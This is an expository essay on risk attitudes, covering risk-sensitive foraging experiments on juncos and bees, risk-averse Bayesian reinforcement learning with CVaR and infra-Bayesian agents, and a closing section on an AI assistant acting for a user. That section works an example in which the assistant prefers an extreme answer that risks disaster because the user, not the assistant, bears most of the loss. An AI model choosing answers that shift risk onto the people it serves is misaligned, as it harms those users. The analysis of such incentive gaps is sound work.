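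Learning with a fixed attitude to risk can explain much of the volatility of stock prices, so the case for putting beliefs into the utility function rests more on the size of the equity premium. That evidence, however, is about a representative consumer, whose risk aversion is an average over people with different wealth. If bold investors own most of the stocks and lose heavily in a crash, cautious investors then hold a larger share of the wealth, and the average rises even though no individual's attitude to risk has changed.

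## Foraging animals: need, expectation and sampling

A small bird in winter needs enough energy at dusk to survive a night in which it cannot feed. Biologists have asked how such an animal should choose between two foods with the same average yield, one steady and one variable. They call an animal risk-averse if it prefers the steady food and risk-prone if it prefers the variable one. "Risk" here means variation in the amount of food, not danger from predators.

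### The energy-budget rule

Around 1980, Thomas Caraco and other biologists suggested that the choice should depend on whether the animal expects to meet its need. D. W. Stephens put the idea into its standard form in 1981, and Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, set out his model. Suppose a bird has reserves x, needs reserves of D at dusk, and has n feeding choices left, each with a mean yield of m and a standard deviation of σ. If the bird keeps to one food, its chance of survival is roughly

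Φ( (x + n·m − D) / (σ√n) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The top of the fraction is the surplus the bird expects at dusk. If the surplus is positive, a larger σ pulls the fraction down towards zero and lowers the chance of survival. If it is negative, a larger σ pulls the fraction up towards zero and raises the chance. A bird that expects to meet its need should therefore eat the steady food, and one that expects to fall short should eat the variable food. This is the energy-budget rule. The reserves x are a fact about the bird's body, but m is its estimate of what the rest of the day will bring.

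Suppose the bird has 10 units, needs 20 to survive and has five choices left. If it believes the mean yield is 2.2 per choice, it should expect to reach 21 and survive on the steady food, but to have only about a 0.59 chance of surviving on variable food with a standard deviation of 2 per choice. If it believes the mean is 1.8, it should expect to reach 19 and die on the steady food, but to have about a 0.41 chance of surviving on the variable food.

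The lower estimate changes the bird's attitude to risk. This isn't an odds effect, even though the belief is about the food. Both foods have the same mean, so a lower estimate of it doesn't in itself favour either. The change in attitude also affects whether the bird should take an unrelated bet that immediately wins or loses 2 units. A bird that believes the mean is 2.2 should refuse if there is any chance of losing, because a loss would leave it with 8 units, and steady food couldn't then bring it to 20. A bird that believes the mean is 1.8 should accept if its chance of winning is above about 21%. A win would take it to 12 units, from which steady food is enough, while a loss would only lower its chance of survival from 0.41 to 0.25.

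The basic utility is a step. At dusk, reserves below D are worth nothing and all reserves above D are worth the same, whatever the bird believes. Houston and Rosenström point out that the step becomes an S-shaped curve while there is still time to feed. In the formula above, the curve changes from bending upward to bending downward at x = D − n·m, where the bird expects to meet its need exactly. That point is at 9 units for the bird that believes m is 2.2 and at 11 for the bird that believes it is 1.8, so at 10 units the curve bends downward for the first bird and upward for the second.

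Stephens's bird picks one food for the rest of the day, but the rule also holds for a bird that can choose again after every meal. Such a bird can stop gambling once it is ahead. Suppose a variable meal is equally likely to bring a gain of 3.8 units or a loss of 0.2 (the energy spent on an empty search), so the mean is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 2. A bird that takes five of these meals survives half the time, which shows that the normal curve is only a rough guide for so few meals. A bird that switches to steady food as soon as its wins outnumber its losses survives 69% of the time.

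An animal may also need one level of energy to survive and a higher one to breed. It may then do best with moderately variable food, which sometimes lets it breed without endangering its survival. Houston and Rosenström use this to illustrate a finding that rufous hummingbirds preferred a moderately variable option to both a steady and a highly variable one.

### The junco experiments

In *An empirical demonstration of risk-sensitive foraging preferences*, Caraco, Martindale and Whittam (1980) gave yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, a choice between a constant number of seeds and a variable number with the same mean. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* reports that the utility curves derived from these choices were concave when the birds had a high energy budget and convex when they had a low one.

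In *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, Caraco (1981) followed this with 84 experiments on four birds of a related species. The birds lived at 10°C with ten hours of light, and each needed about 765 millet seeds a day. A bird ate about 163 of these in the first ninety minutes, which left 602 for the rest of the day. Caraco then withheld food for one to four hours before feeding the bird at a controlled rate.

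| Energy budget | Hours without food | Seeds per hour | Seeds by dusk at that rate (602 needed) | Steady preferred | No clear preference | Variable preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 120 | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Negative | 4 | 60 | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

On the first 24 visits of each experiment, only one dish held food at a time. The bird visited each dish 12 times and got the same total from both. It then chose freely between the dishes 25 times. For example, one dish might always hold four seeds, while the other held either two or six with equal probability. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of the same dish as a preference.

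Expectation may not have caused the switch. Caraco thought the forced visits would give each bird an estimate of its energy budget for the day, which is the expectation the rule depends on. But the birds on a negative budget had also gone without food for four hours instead of one, so either their greater hunger or their poorer food supply could have changed their choices.

The gamble could not have saved the birds in Caraco's early experiments. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) explain in *Risky Theories* that these experiments made the wait after each meal proportional to its size, to hold the bird's intake at the planned rate. A bird that drew eight seeds had to wait longer for its next meal, so it was no more likely to reach 602 by dusk. If it had understood this, it would have had no reason to prefer the variable dish. Presumably the birds were following a habit that works in the wild, where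 a lucky find doesn't delay the next one.

The varying waits are also a problem because they may have drawn the hungry birds to the variable dish for a reason unrelated to survival. In the studies that Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed, animals always preferred variable delays to fixed ones. Each extra seed would have added a minute to the wait at 60 seeds an hour, compared with half a minute at 120, so the delays would have varied more for the hungry birds.

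Caraco and his colleagues answered this criticism in 1990 by changing the temperature instead of the feeding rate. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between four seeds on every visit and an even chance of one or seven. They preferred the variable option at 1°C and the constant one at 19°C. The amounts and timing of the food were the same at both temperatures, but the birds needed more energy in the cold. The experiment is better evidence for the rule than the earlier ones, though it varied the birds' need and not their expectation of food.

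Other animals have mostly failed to show the switch. Kacelnik and Bateson tabulated 59 studies of 28 species. When the amount of food varied, the animals were usually risk-averse and sometimes indifferent, and their energy budget mattered in only some of the studies. Houston and Rosenström cite a later count by Kacelnik and El Mouden (2013), in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch. Kacelnik and El Mouden suspected that publication bias had inflated even this success rate, and they found that failures had become more common over time. They also argued that nobody should have expected the early experiments to support the rule, mainly because the theory made the implausible assumption that the animals knew all the probabilities.

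If the animals didn't know the probabilities, the failures are also hard to interpret. Houston and Rosenström note that experimenters may misjudge the environment that an animal expects and has evolved to live in. A laboratory rat that has missed a meal may not expect to starve, in which case choosing the steady food would follow the rule. But this defence could excuse any failure, so it is worth little unless someone controls or measures the animal's expectation separately.

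*Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* reports a recent experiment in which rats avoided variable patches when travel between patches was quick, but had no preference when travel was slow and food was therefore scarcer. This shift is in the direction the rule predicts, but the rats never came to prefer the variable patches.

### Expectations at equal reserves

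A reviewer of Caraco's 1981 paper suggested that a bird in a chronically poor place might respond differently from one whose good conditions had suddenly got worse. In 2013, John McNamara, Tim Fawcett and Alasdair Houston published a model that produces such a difference. The animal in their model is uncertain how its environment changes, so it uses its past to judge what will come next. Two animals with the same reserves and the same food available today can therefore behave differently. An animal used to plenty expects a bad spell to pass and forages less until good conditions return, while one used to hardship expects the bad spell to last and has to keep foraging.

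The model is about how hard an animal should work for food, and not about which food it should choose. The same reasoning can be applied to the bird with 10 units. Let w be the probability it assigns to a mean yield of 2.2 for the rest of the day, with 1.8 as the only alternative. Steady food now saves it with probability w. Variable food saves it with probability

0.59w + 0.41(1 − w)

so steady food is better whenever w is above ½. If the bird's past has taught it that bad mornings usually improve, w might be 0.8. Steady food then gives it a survival chance of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for variable food. If its past has taught it the opposite and w is 0.2, the chances are 0.20 and 0.45, and it should gamble.

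*Risk attitudes in a changing environment* presents an evolutionary model of risk-taking. In the model, conditions vary at random but tend to persist, so an animal's current options are evidence about its future. The model predicts that an animal's risk preferences depend on its past as well as its current state.

In the wild, an animal's reserves and expectations are hard to separate. A thin animal has probably had a run of bad days, so its reserves are evidence about its environment. An animal that responded only to its reserves could therefore behave much as if it had kept track of past conditions. An experimenter who withholds food may be changing what the animal expects as well as how hungry it is.

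### Risk aversion from bad luck

An animal may avoid variable food without taking its needs into account. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) proposed that apparent risk aversion in people and organisations can result from learning rather than from a trait. They called this the hot stove effect, after the proverbial cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids all stoves, even pleasantly warm ones.

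The effect arises because a learner corrects its overestimates more readily than its underestimates. It keeps choosing an option it overrates and soon discovers the error, but it avoids an option it underrates and so gets no evidence that would change its mind.

Suppose a steady food always yields 1 unit and a variable food yields 0 or 2 with equal probability. A learner knows the steady yield and starts by trying the variable food. It keeps choosing the variable food as long as that food's average yield so far is at least 1, and otherwise switches permanently to the steady food. It aims only to get the most food and has no aversion to variation. Half of all such learners get nothing on the first try and switch. The rest try the variable food again, after which their estimates of its yield average 1.5. Those that switched still estimate 0, so the average estimate across all learners is 0.75,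 although the true mean is 1.

| Tries available | Learners still choosing the variable food |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 38% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 8% |

Given enough time, nearly every learner comes to prefer the steady food because it believes, wrongly, that the variable food yields less. This is an odds effect in which the beliefs err systematically in one direction. An observer who saw only the final choices would wrongly conclude that almost all the learners disliked risk.

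The learner in this example is unusually hasty, but in 2007 Denrell showed that even a risk-neutral learner with an optimal policy can come to prefer a sure thing to an uncertain option with the same mean and a symmetric distribution. An optimal learner values information, as the coin player did in the game with unknown odds, but at some point it expects to lose more from further trials than it would gain from what they reveal. It may then give up on a good option after a run of bad luck. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the argument to learners that never abandon an option and only choose it less often when they think it inferior.

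The bias can also favour risk. Suppose the variable food yields about 1.05 units nineteen times out of twenty and nothing otherwise, which keeps its mean at 1. After 13 tries, just over half the learners have never had an empty portion, and they still prefer the variable food. Denrell likewise found that risk-seeking can emerge when the bad outcomes are rare and severe. He also concluded that people take more risks if they can see what the rejected option would have yielded, as expected if missing information causes the aversion to risk.

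### Simulated bees

Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, found the same kind of aversion in simulated bumblebees. The bees flew over a field of blue and yellow flowers, and a small neural network controlled when they changed direction. Over 500 generations, a genetic algorithm selected the bees that collected the most nectar. The network's reward was the actual amount of nectar, with no curved utility function. During evolution, one colour always held 0.7 µl, while the other held 1 µl in a fifth of its flowers and nothing in the rest. The colours swapped contents at some point in each bee's life, so a bee had to learn to do well. Five of the ten evolutionary runs produced bees that learned.

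Niv and colleagues then tested these bees on new flowers, one colour with a constant 0.5 µl and the other with 1 µl in half its flowers. The bees clearly preferred the constant flowers, although both colours averaged 0.5 µl. They could have evolved this preference because the constant flowers had also been the richer ones during their evolution. The researchers therefore evolved new populations in a world with two constant flowers, of 0.8 and 0.3 µl. These bees also avoided the variable flowers, even though they had never met one before.

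A simplified version of the bees' learning rule changes the estimate W for a flower type after a reward R by

ΔW = η(R − W)

where η is the learning rate. The rates that evolved were around 0.8, which suits a world that changes quickly but gives the latest flower most of the weight. A bee that expects 0.5 µl from the variable type and finds a full flower raises its estimate to 0.9. If it finds an empty one, the estimate drops to 0.1. It now prefers the constant type, and while it visits constant flowers the estimate of 0.1 stays where it is.

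Suppose a bee picks the type with the higher estimate 90% of the time and the other type 10% of the time. After a full variable flower, it quickly returns to that type, so it soon finds an empty one. After an empty one, it takes ten choices, on average, to try that type again. In the long run, the last variable flower it visited was empty for 90% of its choices, and only 18% of its visits are to the variable type. Niv and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild assumptions about how the bee chooses, it visits the variable type less than half the time at any learning rate above zero, and less often the faster it learns.

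Live bumblebees behave similarly. Niv and colleagues wanted to explain an experiment by Leslie Real in which bees made about 85% of their visits to flowers that always held 2 µl of nectar, when a third of the alternative flowers held 6 µl and the rest held none. The simplified calculation gives 86%, but the match depends on the 90% figure, which was picked for convenience.

Avoiding variable flowers doesn't reduce these bees' nectar intake when the two types have equal means, but it can when the variable type has the higher mean. If the full variable flowers held 1.5 µl, the variable type would provide 50% more nectar on average than the constant type, but the bee in the simplified version would still make only 18% of its visits to it. The bee would collect about 0.55 µl per visit, instead of the 0.75 µl it would average by visiting only variable flowers.

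But learning doesn't always lead to risk aversion. Houston and Rosenström describe an animal that has to sample both options and remembers recent outcomes best. If the variable option yields a long run of zeros followed by a long run of twos, the animal will value it at nearly 2. If the order is reversed, the animal will value it at nearly 0. They also list experiments in which pigeons, rats, macaques and people preferred an even chance of a large or small reward to a fixed reward equal to the average of the two.

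### Telling need from sampling

Biased sampling can't easily explain the behavior of Caraco's hungry juncos. The forced visits gave each bird the same total from both dishes, and the birds then preferred the variable dish in 19 of 20 experiments. The energy-budget rule can't explain the behavior of the simulated bees, which had no reserves and could not starve. But both mechanisms could operate in the same animal, and either could explain why a well-fed bird avoids variable food.

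An experiment could isolate the effect of a bird's expectation by changing it while holding the bird's reserves and knowledge of the food constant. Suppose birds first learn that a blue light in the afternoon means an extra meal of 2 units before dusk and a yellow light means no extra meal. The light is unrelated to the contents of two dishes, one steady and one variable. All the birds then make the same number of forced visits to each dish and receive the same total from both. In the test, every bird has 10 units, needs 20 and has five choices left, each yielding a mean of 1.8 units. After each choice, it can see what the other dish held.

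Under the blue light, steady food and the extra meal would bring the bird to 21, so by the energy-budget rule it should choose the steady dish. Under the yellow light, steady food would bring it only to 19, so it should choose the variable dish. If biased sampling fully explains the aversion to the variable dish, the light should make no difference, and the aversion should be weak under both colours because every bird has seen what both dishes yield. A third group could choose without forced visits or a view of the other dish. If those birds avoided the variable dish more than the others did under the same light, the difference would measure the effect of biased sampling.

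The order of choices would also help distinguish the energy-budget rule from learning. Houston and Rosenström showed that a bird that follows the rule in repeated choices never leaves the variable food because of a loss, since a loss puts it further behind on energy. A fast learner leaves after a bad outcome and stays after a good one. Experimenters have seen this pattern in monkeys and often in people, and rats usually return to a variable option after a good outcome. That evidence favours learning, but the rule's prediction is strongest for an animal close to its survival threshold, so the most informative sequences would come from hungry birds late in the day.

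## Algorithms that penalise their own uncertainty

The simulated bees avoided variable flowers although their reward was simply the amount of nectar, and an agent facing ruin may also be careful without being designed to be. An engineer can also build in caution deliberately, by making an algorithm consider more than a plan's average result over the posterior. The usual method is to give extra weight to the hypotheses under which the plan does badly. The agent's behaviour can then change when evidence makes it surer of its estimates, even if the estimates themselves stay the same.

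### Chance and model uncertainty

Suppose an agent can toss a fair coin or the earlier coin with unknown weighting (0.8 or 0.2, equally likely). A win pays 1 and a loss pays nothing, so both coins pay ½ on average. The agent is unsure how either coin will land, but with the second it is also unsure of the weighting. Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty about outcomes aleatoric and uncertainty about the model epistemic. More tosses reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

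Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a common risk measure. At risk level α, it is the average result over the worst 1 − α share of cases. With α = 0 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst case.

CVaR depends heavily on what counts as a case. If each toss is a case and α is 0.5, both coins have a CVaR of 0, because the worst half of the tosses are all losses. If each hypothesis is a case, scored by its average payout, the fair coin has a CVaR of 0.5 and the other coin has a CVaR of 0.2. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines CVaR over hypotheses. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) instead applies it to the total return, which makes an agent averse to both chance and model uncertainty. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control and Markov Decision Processes*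 (2024) uses a separate risk measure for each.

### A penalty that shrinks with data

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that moves between states, collects rewards and doesn't know how its actions affect the next state. The agent values a state s by

V(s) = max over actions a of CVaR<sub>H</sub>[ r<sub>H</sub>(s, a) + γ × E<sub>H</sub> V(s′) ]

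where H is a hypothesis weighted by the posterior, r<sub>H</sub> is the expected reward under H, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The expectation inside the brackets averages over chance, and the CVaR outside them penalises uncertainty about the model.

Their main theorem compares this value with the value the same policy would have if the agent knew the true model. With a lot of data, the cautious value is lower on average, and each step contributes a penalty of

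γ × σ × φ(z) / ((1 − α) × √N)

Here N is the number of observations, σ measures how much the value of the next state varies (it is larger for states the agent rarely visits), φ is the standard normal density, and z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution. The penalty grows with α and shrinks as 1/√N.

To see the effect on choices, suppose a familiar option pays 0.5 on average and a new one has an estimated average of 0.6. The posterior for the new option's average is normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√N after N trials, and the estimate stays at 0.6 throughout.

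| Risk level α | Penalty, in posterior standard deviations | Trials before the agent prefers the new option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 1.40 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 1.75 | 308 |
| 0.99 | 2.67 | 711 |

With a fixed α, the agent therefore becomes bolder as evidence accumulates. This isn't an odds effect, because its estimate of the average never changes. The agent doesn't develop a general taste for risk either. If nothing else depends on its budget, it accepts a bet on an unrelated coin with known odds whenever the chance of winning exceeds ½, both before and after the trials.

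The penalty can still affect a side bet indirectly. In the first section, one successful trial of the project lowered the threshold of a risk-neutral agent holding 1 unit from ½ to ⅓. An agent with α = 0.5 still sees no surplus in the project after that trial, so its threshold stays at ½. After a second success, its threshold falls to 0.30, compared with 0.27 for the risk-neutral agent.

Whether the penalty fades also depends on where the data come from. Wang and Zhou's theorem assumes that the number of observations of every state under the policy grows in proportion to the total. As in the hot stove effect, an agent that avoids an option learns nothing more about it, so the penalty on that option stays. The hot stove effect starts with bad luck, but here the penalty alone can make the agent avoid the option.

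### Sampling from the posterior

Wang and Zhou's algorithm explores by approximating the penalty from a random sample. At the start of each episode, it draws about 1/(1 − α) hypotheses from the posterior and computes the policy with the best CVaR over that sample. It follows this policy for a fixed number of steps, then updates the posterior.

With α = 0.8, the algorithm draws five hypotheses and scores each action by its lowest value among the five. With α = 0, it draws one, which is Thompson sampling. A single draw lands above the posterior median half the time, but all five draws do so only once in 32. A higher α therefore makes the algorithm less likely to try an uncertain option.

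In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chose among ten actions whose average rewards depended on three observed numbers. With α at 0.5 or 0.8, it had less regret than Thompson sampling. With α at 0.9, it had the least regret after about 50,000 rounds but the most after 200,000. Strong caution helped while data were scarce but later kept the agent from finding better actions.

Another experiment used Frozen Lake, a game on a four-by-four grid with slippery ice and four holes. A player that falls into a hole has an unknown probability of getting out on each attempt. Of the four risk levels (α) tested, the best was 0.99 when that probability was 0.1, 0.9 when it was 0.2, and 0.8 when it was 0.6 or 0.8. Levels of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 all beat Thompson sampling. Because the best level depended on the probability of escape, which the player had to learn, someone choosing α in advance would have to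 guess that probability. More cautious settings also took longer to run, with an average of 10 seconds for Thompson sampling, 34 for α = 0.9 and 253 for α = 0.99.

The theoretical guarantees are little help in choosing α. For the ten-action type of problem, Wang and Zhou proved a bound on ordinary regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, but at α = 0.8 it includes a constant factor of about 77 million. This makes the bound uninformative over 200,000 rounds, because regret cannot exceed 200,000 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the theorem assumes. The proof also covers a version with extra exploration, which did much worse in the experiment than the plain one.

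### Attitudes learned in training

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks with memory on many related tasks, so that the networks learned an attitude to uncertainty from experience. The paper distinguishes risk, where the agent can calculate the odds, from ambiguity, where it has no good basis for assigning any.

A change to the training gave the network an attitude to risk. After each action, a simulator drew several possible next states and weighted them in proportion to e<sup>βV</sup>, where V is the network's current estimate of a state's value. A positive β therefore favoured states that the network rated high, and a negative β favoured those it rated low. With this training, the network values an action at approximately the mean value of its possible next states plus β times the variance. In the test, it chose between an urn that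 always paid 0 and one with ten marbles, each worth 1, 0 or −1. Networks with β = −1 mostly chose the sure urn, and those with higher values of β gambled more.

To study ambiguity, the researchers trained 20 networks on urns with red, white and green marbles. The networks' value estimates agreed on familiar urns and diverged on new colours. Another network then learned to choose urns using those estimates, this time with blue marbles as well. The researchers tested it with yellow marbles, which none of the networks had seen. It avoided urns with many yellow marbles if blue ones had brought penalties in training, and preferred such urns if blue ones had brought large rewards. Agents collecting marbles in a simulated room treated new grey marbles similarly.

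Some of this may be an odds effect. An agent that has lost money on one unfamiliar colour has some reason to expect losses on the next, so an ordinary Bayesian with a prior over new colours could behave the same way. In his argument about ambiguity, Daniel Ellsberg checked for this by switching the winning colour. People still preferred the urn with known contents, which no single prior over the other urn can explain. The tests with yellow marbles included no such switch.

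Grau-Moya and colleagues also described an ambiguity-averse agent that holds several priors and judges each action by the least favourable one. As data accumulate, the priors move closer together and the choice among them matters less. In their phrase, learning reduces ambiguity to risk. An agent that is also averse to risk would remain cautious about the risk that is left.

### Caution that persists

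Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, studied such an agent in a bandit problem with few rounds. Their risk measure repeatedly draws two possible outcomes, averages the worse of each pair, and mixes the result with the ordinary mean. An outcome includes the reward and the updated posterior, so the measure penalises chance as well as model uncertainty.

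In each round, the agent divided 3 whole units of capital among five actions. It had to learn the actions' average returns, which were between 0.3 and 0.7 per unit. Ruszczyński and Zhang trained each version for 5,000 episodes and tested it on 10,000. With four rounds, the cautious version's rewards varied less and sometimes averaged higher. They suggested that caution made up for a crude approximation of the value function.

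With eight rounds, the risk-neutral version earned 13.01 on average with a standard deviation of 2.41, and the cautious version earned 12.96 with a standard deviation of 2.34. Choosing at random would earn 12. If the test episodes were independent, the difference in averages is about one and a half times its sampling error, so it may be noise. The reduction in standard deviation is less likely to be noise, but it is small. Once the agent has found the best action, it can reduce the remaining risk only by spreading its capital over worse ones, however much data it has.

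An agent can also stay cautious because it does not assign probabilities to some hypotheses. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI safety research, the agent represents this kind of uncertainty as a set of hypotheses and judges each policy by the hypothesis under which it does worst. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built such an agent and tested it on a bandit with traps (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026).

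One arm won 1 unit with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the agent could also lose 1,000 units by pulling the better-looking arm. The reported regrets imply a 1% chance of this on each pull and 100 pulls per run. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in the table maximised their expected reward on each pull.

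| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2. The wrong prior had to be extreme to cause this much regret. Compared with the other arm, the better-looking arm gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a Bayesian who knows which arm looks better will avoid it whenever they think the probability of a risky world is above 4%.

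In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret amounts to choosing the worse arm 99 times out of 100. Even if the Bayesian agent lost the full 960 in every risky world, that would add only 9.6 to its average regret. The infra-Bayesian policy therefore gives up more reward than it saves on average if the 1% estimate is right, but it protects against large losses if the estimate is badly wrong. The agent's caution doesn't fade, because it would have to pull the better arm to learn that the arm is safe.

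In another of Aryal and colleagues' tests, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism reset the odds each round. One arm's chance of winning could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and the other's from 40% to 80%. Because the odds were reset each round, more data would not have justified taking more risk. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the arm with at least a 40% chance of winning, however often the other arm had won so far.

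### Plans that later evidence overturns

An agent that reapplies CVaR to each new posterior may reject its earlier plan. Suppose an agent with α = 0.5 has a coin that wins with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad. The agent will watch one toss and may then bet 1 unit at even money on the next. The bet gains 0.6 units on average if the coin is good and loses 0.6 if it is bad.

Before the first toss, the bad coin makes up the worst half of the posterior. A plan to bet only after a win would gain 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 on average with the good coin and lose 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 on average with the bad one. The plan's CVaR is therefore −0.12, which is lower than the 0 from never betting, so the agent plans never to bet.

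Suppose the toss wins, which raises the probability of a good coin to 0.8. The worst half of the posterior now consists of the remaining 0.2 for the bad coin and 0.3 for the good one. The bet is worth (0.2 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × 0.6)/0.5 = 0.12, so the agent takes it. The agent could foresee this posterior when it made the plan, so it had already accounted for what it would learn from a win. Yet it would now pay up to 0.12 to restore the bet if it had been withdrawn, although before the toss it would have paid up to the same amount to have it withdrawn.

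A Bayesian that maximises the average has no such conflict. The plan to bet after a win is worth 0.18 in advance, which is the one-half chance of that win times the 0.36 the bet is then worth. According to *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), applying any static risk measure unchanged to the remaining payoffs in each period may give inconsistent evaluations.

Nested risk measures solve the problem by working backwards. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, included the posterior in the state, so that, written for rewards instead of costs,

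V<sub>n</sub>(s, π) = max over actions a of CVaR<sub>H</sub>[ r<sub>H</sub>(s, a) + E<sub>H</sub> V<sub>n−1</sub>(s′, π′) ]

where π′ is the posterior after the next observation. In the coin example, the position is worth 0.12 after a win and 0 after a loss, when the agent declines to bet. Before the toss it is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096 with the good coin and 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024 with the bad one. The CVaR is 0.024, so the agent plans to bet after a win and later does so.

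Wang and Zhou's value function is also nested, but it holds the posterior fixed throughout each episode's plan. Nesting makes a plan consistent only with the learning that the plan takes into account, so if the first toss belonged to one episode and the bet to the next, an agent using their exact objective would reject the bet in advance and accept it after a win.

### The cost of nesting

The nested value is harder to interpret than a static one. In the example, an agent using it accepts a plan that loses 0.12 on average if the coin is bad, and values that case at +0.024. The value is positive because the calculation uses the bad coin's odds for the first toss but the more favourable posterior for the bet. Lin and colleagues proved that nested CVaR is never less pessimistic than a static version, but their static version also averages later rounds over the posterior. Nested CVaR can be less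 cautious than a static version that holds one hypothesis fixed throughout.

It can also be far too cautious, because it penalises each round separately. For example, suppose a fair coin pays 1 for a win and is tossed 100 times, and the payoff is valued by the average of the worse of two draws. Applied to the total, this measure gives about 47, since wins and losses largely cancel out. Applied after every toss, it gives ¼ per toss, or 25 in all, even though the total has the same distribution and the only difference is when the results are learned.

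*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this as giving up law invariance, the requirement that prospects with the same distribution have the same value. Whoever sets α for a nested measure therefore has to consider how often the agent will receive news, as well as how much risk is acceptable.

Ruszczyński and Zhang cite a proof that, under a few basic conditions, every time-consistent risk measure has a nested form. Consistency alone is a weak reason to prefer a policy, since *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs, under one assumption, nested measures that make a given policy consistent.

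Planning over posteriors also takes a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues note that describing the posterior may take infinitely many numbers unless the modeller picks a convenient family of distributions. The number of component functions in the exact value function also grows exponentially over time, so they used an approximation that keeps it constant. For learning, Ruszczyński and Zhang's regret bound contains the factor 1 + N + N² + … + N<sup>T−1</sup>, where T is the number of rounds and N is the number of draws in the risk measure. With eight rounds, the factor is 8 for a risk-neutral agent using one draw and 255 for a cautious agent using two.

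Infra-Bayesian updating aims for consistency by holding the agent to its original evaluation. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent keeps a record of what its policy would have earned in them and doesn't rescale each hypothesis separately. After a win with the coin, the bet is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 under the good-coin hypothesis and 0.2 × (−0.6) = −0.12 under the bad-coin hypothesis. The worst case is still −0.12, as it was before the toss, so the agent keeps to its plan and refuses, although a Bayesian with an even prior would now put its chance of winning at 68%.

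## An assistant acting for a principal

Many agents act for someone else, the principal, who may bear losses that the agent does not. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that tries to satisfy a user over a conversation. The user's accumulated satisfaction is the budget, and the user leaves if it runs out. The assistant can ask vaguely for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. Suppose one round remains and the budget is 10.

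| Answer | Possible results | Agent's average | Principal's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 8 | 7 |
| Extreme | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 9 | 4.5 |

The agent can lose no more than 10 units, whichever answer fails, so it prefers the extreme answer, which fails half as often as the moderate one. The principal bears the whole loss, perhaps because a very bad answer does damage after the conversation has ended, and prefers the moderate answer by 7 to 4.5. Both are risk-neutral, and they agree about the probabilities and the value of each outcome. They disagree only because the agent does not bear 90 of the 100 units lost in a disaster.

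### When the chance of disaster is a belief

The published example takes the 5% as known. A real assistant would have to estimate it, so let d be the agent's predictive probability that an extreme answer ends in disaster. (This extension is an illustration and not a published result.) With a budget of b and one round left, the agent values its two serious options at

extreme: 10 − d × (10 + min(b, 100))

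moderate: 9 − 0.1 × min(b, 20)

For the principal, the extreme answer is worth 10 − 110d and the moderate one is worth 7, so the extreme answer is better when d is below 3/110, or about 2.7%. The agent's threshold depends on its budget, b. With a budget of up to 20 units, the agent loses everything if either answer fails, so it prefers the extreme answer whenever d is below 10%, the failure rate of the moderate answer. From 20 to 100 units, it loses 20 if the moderate answer fails and b in a disaster, so its threshold is 3/(10 + b). Above 100 units, it can cover the full loss from a disaster, so its threshold is the same as the principal's.

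| Budget | Agent prefers the extreme answer if d is below | Agent and principal disagree if d is between | Agent's choice at d = 5% | Agent's choice at d = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2.7% and 10% | Extreme | Extreme |
| 20 | 10% | 2.7% and 10% | Extreme | Extreme |
| 50 | 5% | 2.7% and 5% | Tie | Extreme |
| 80 | 3.3% | 2.7% and 3.3% | Moderate | Extreme |
| 100 | 2.7% | No disagreement | Moderate | Extreme |

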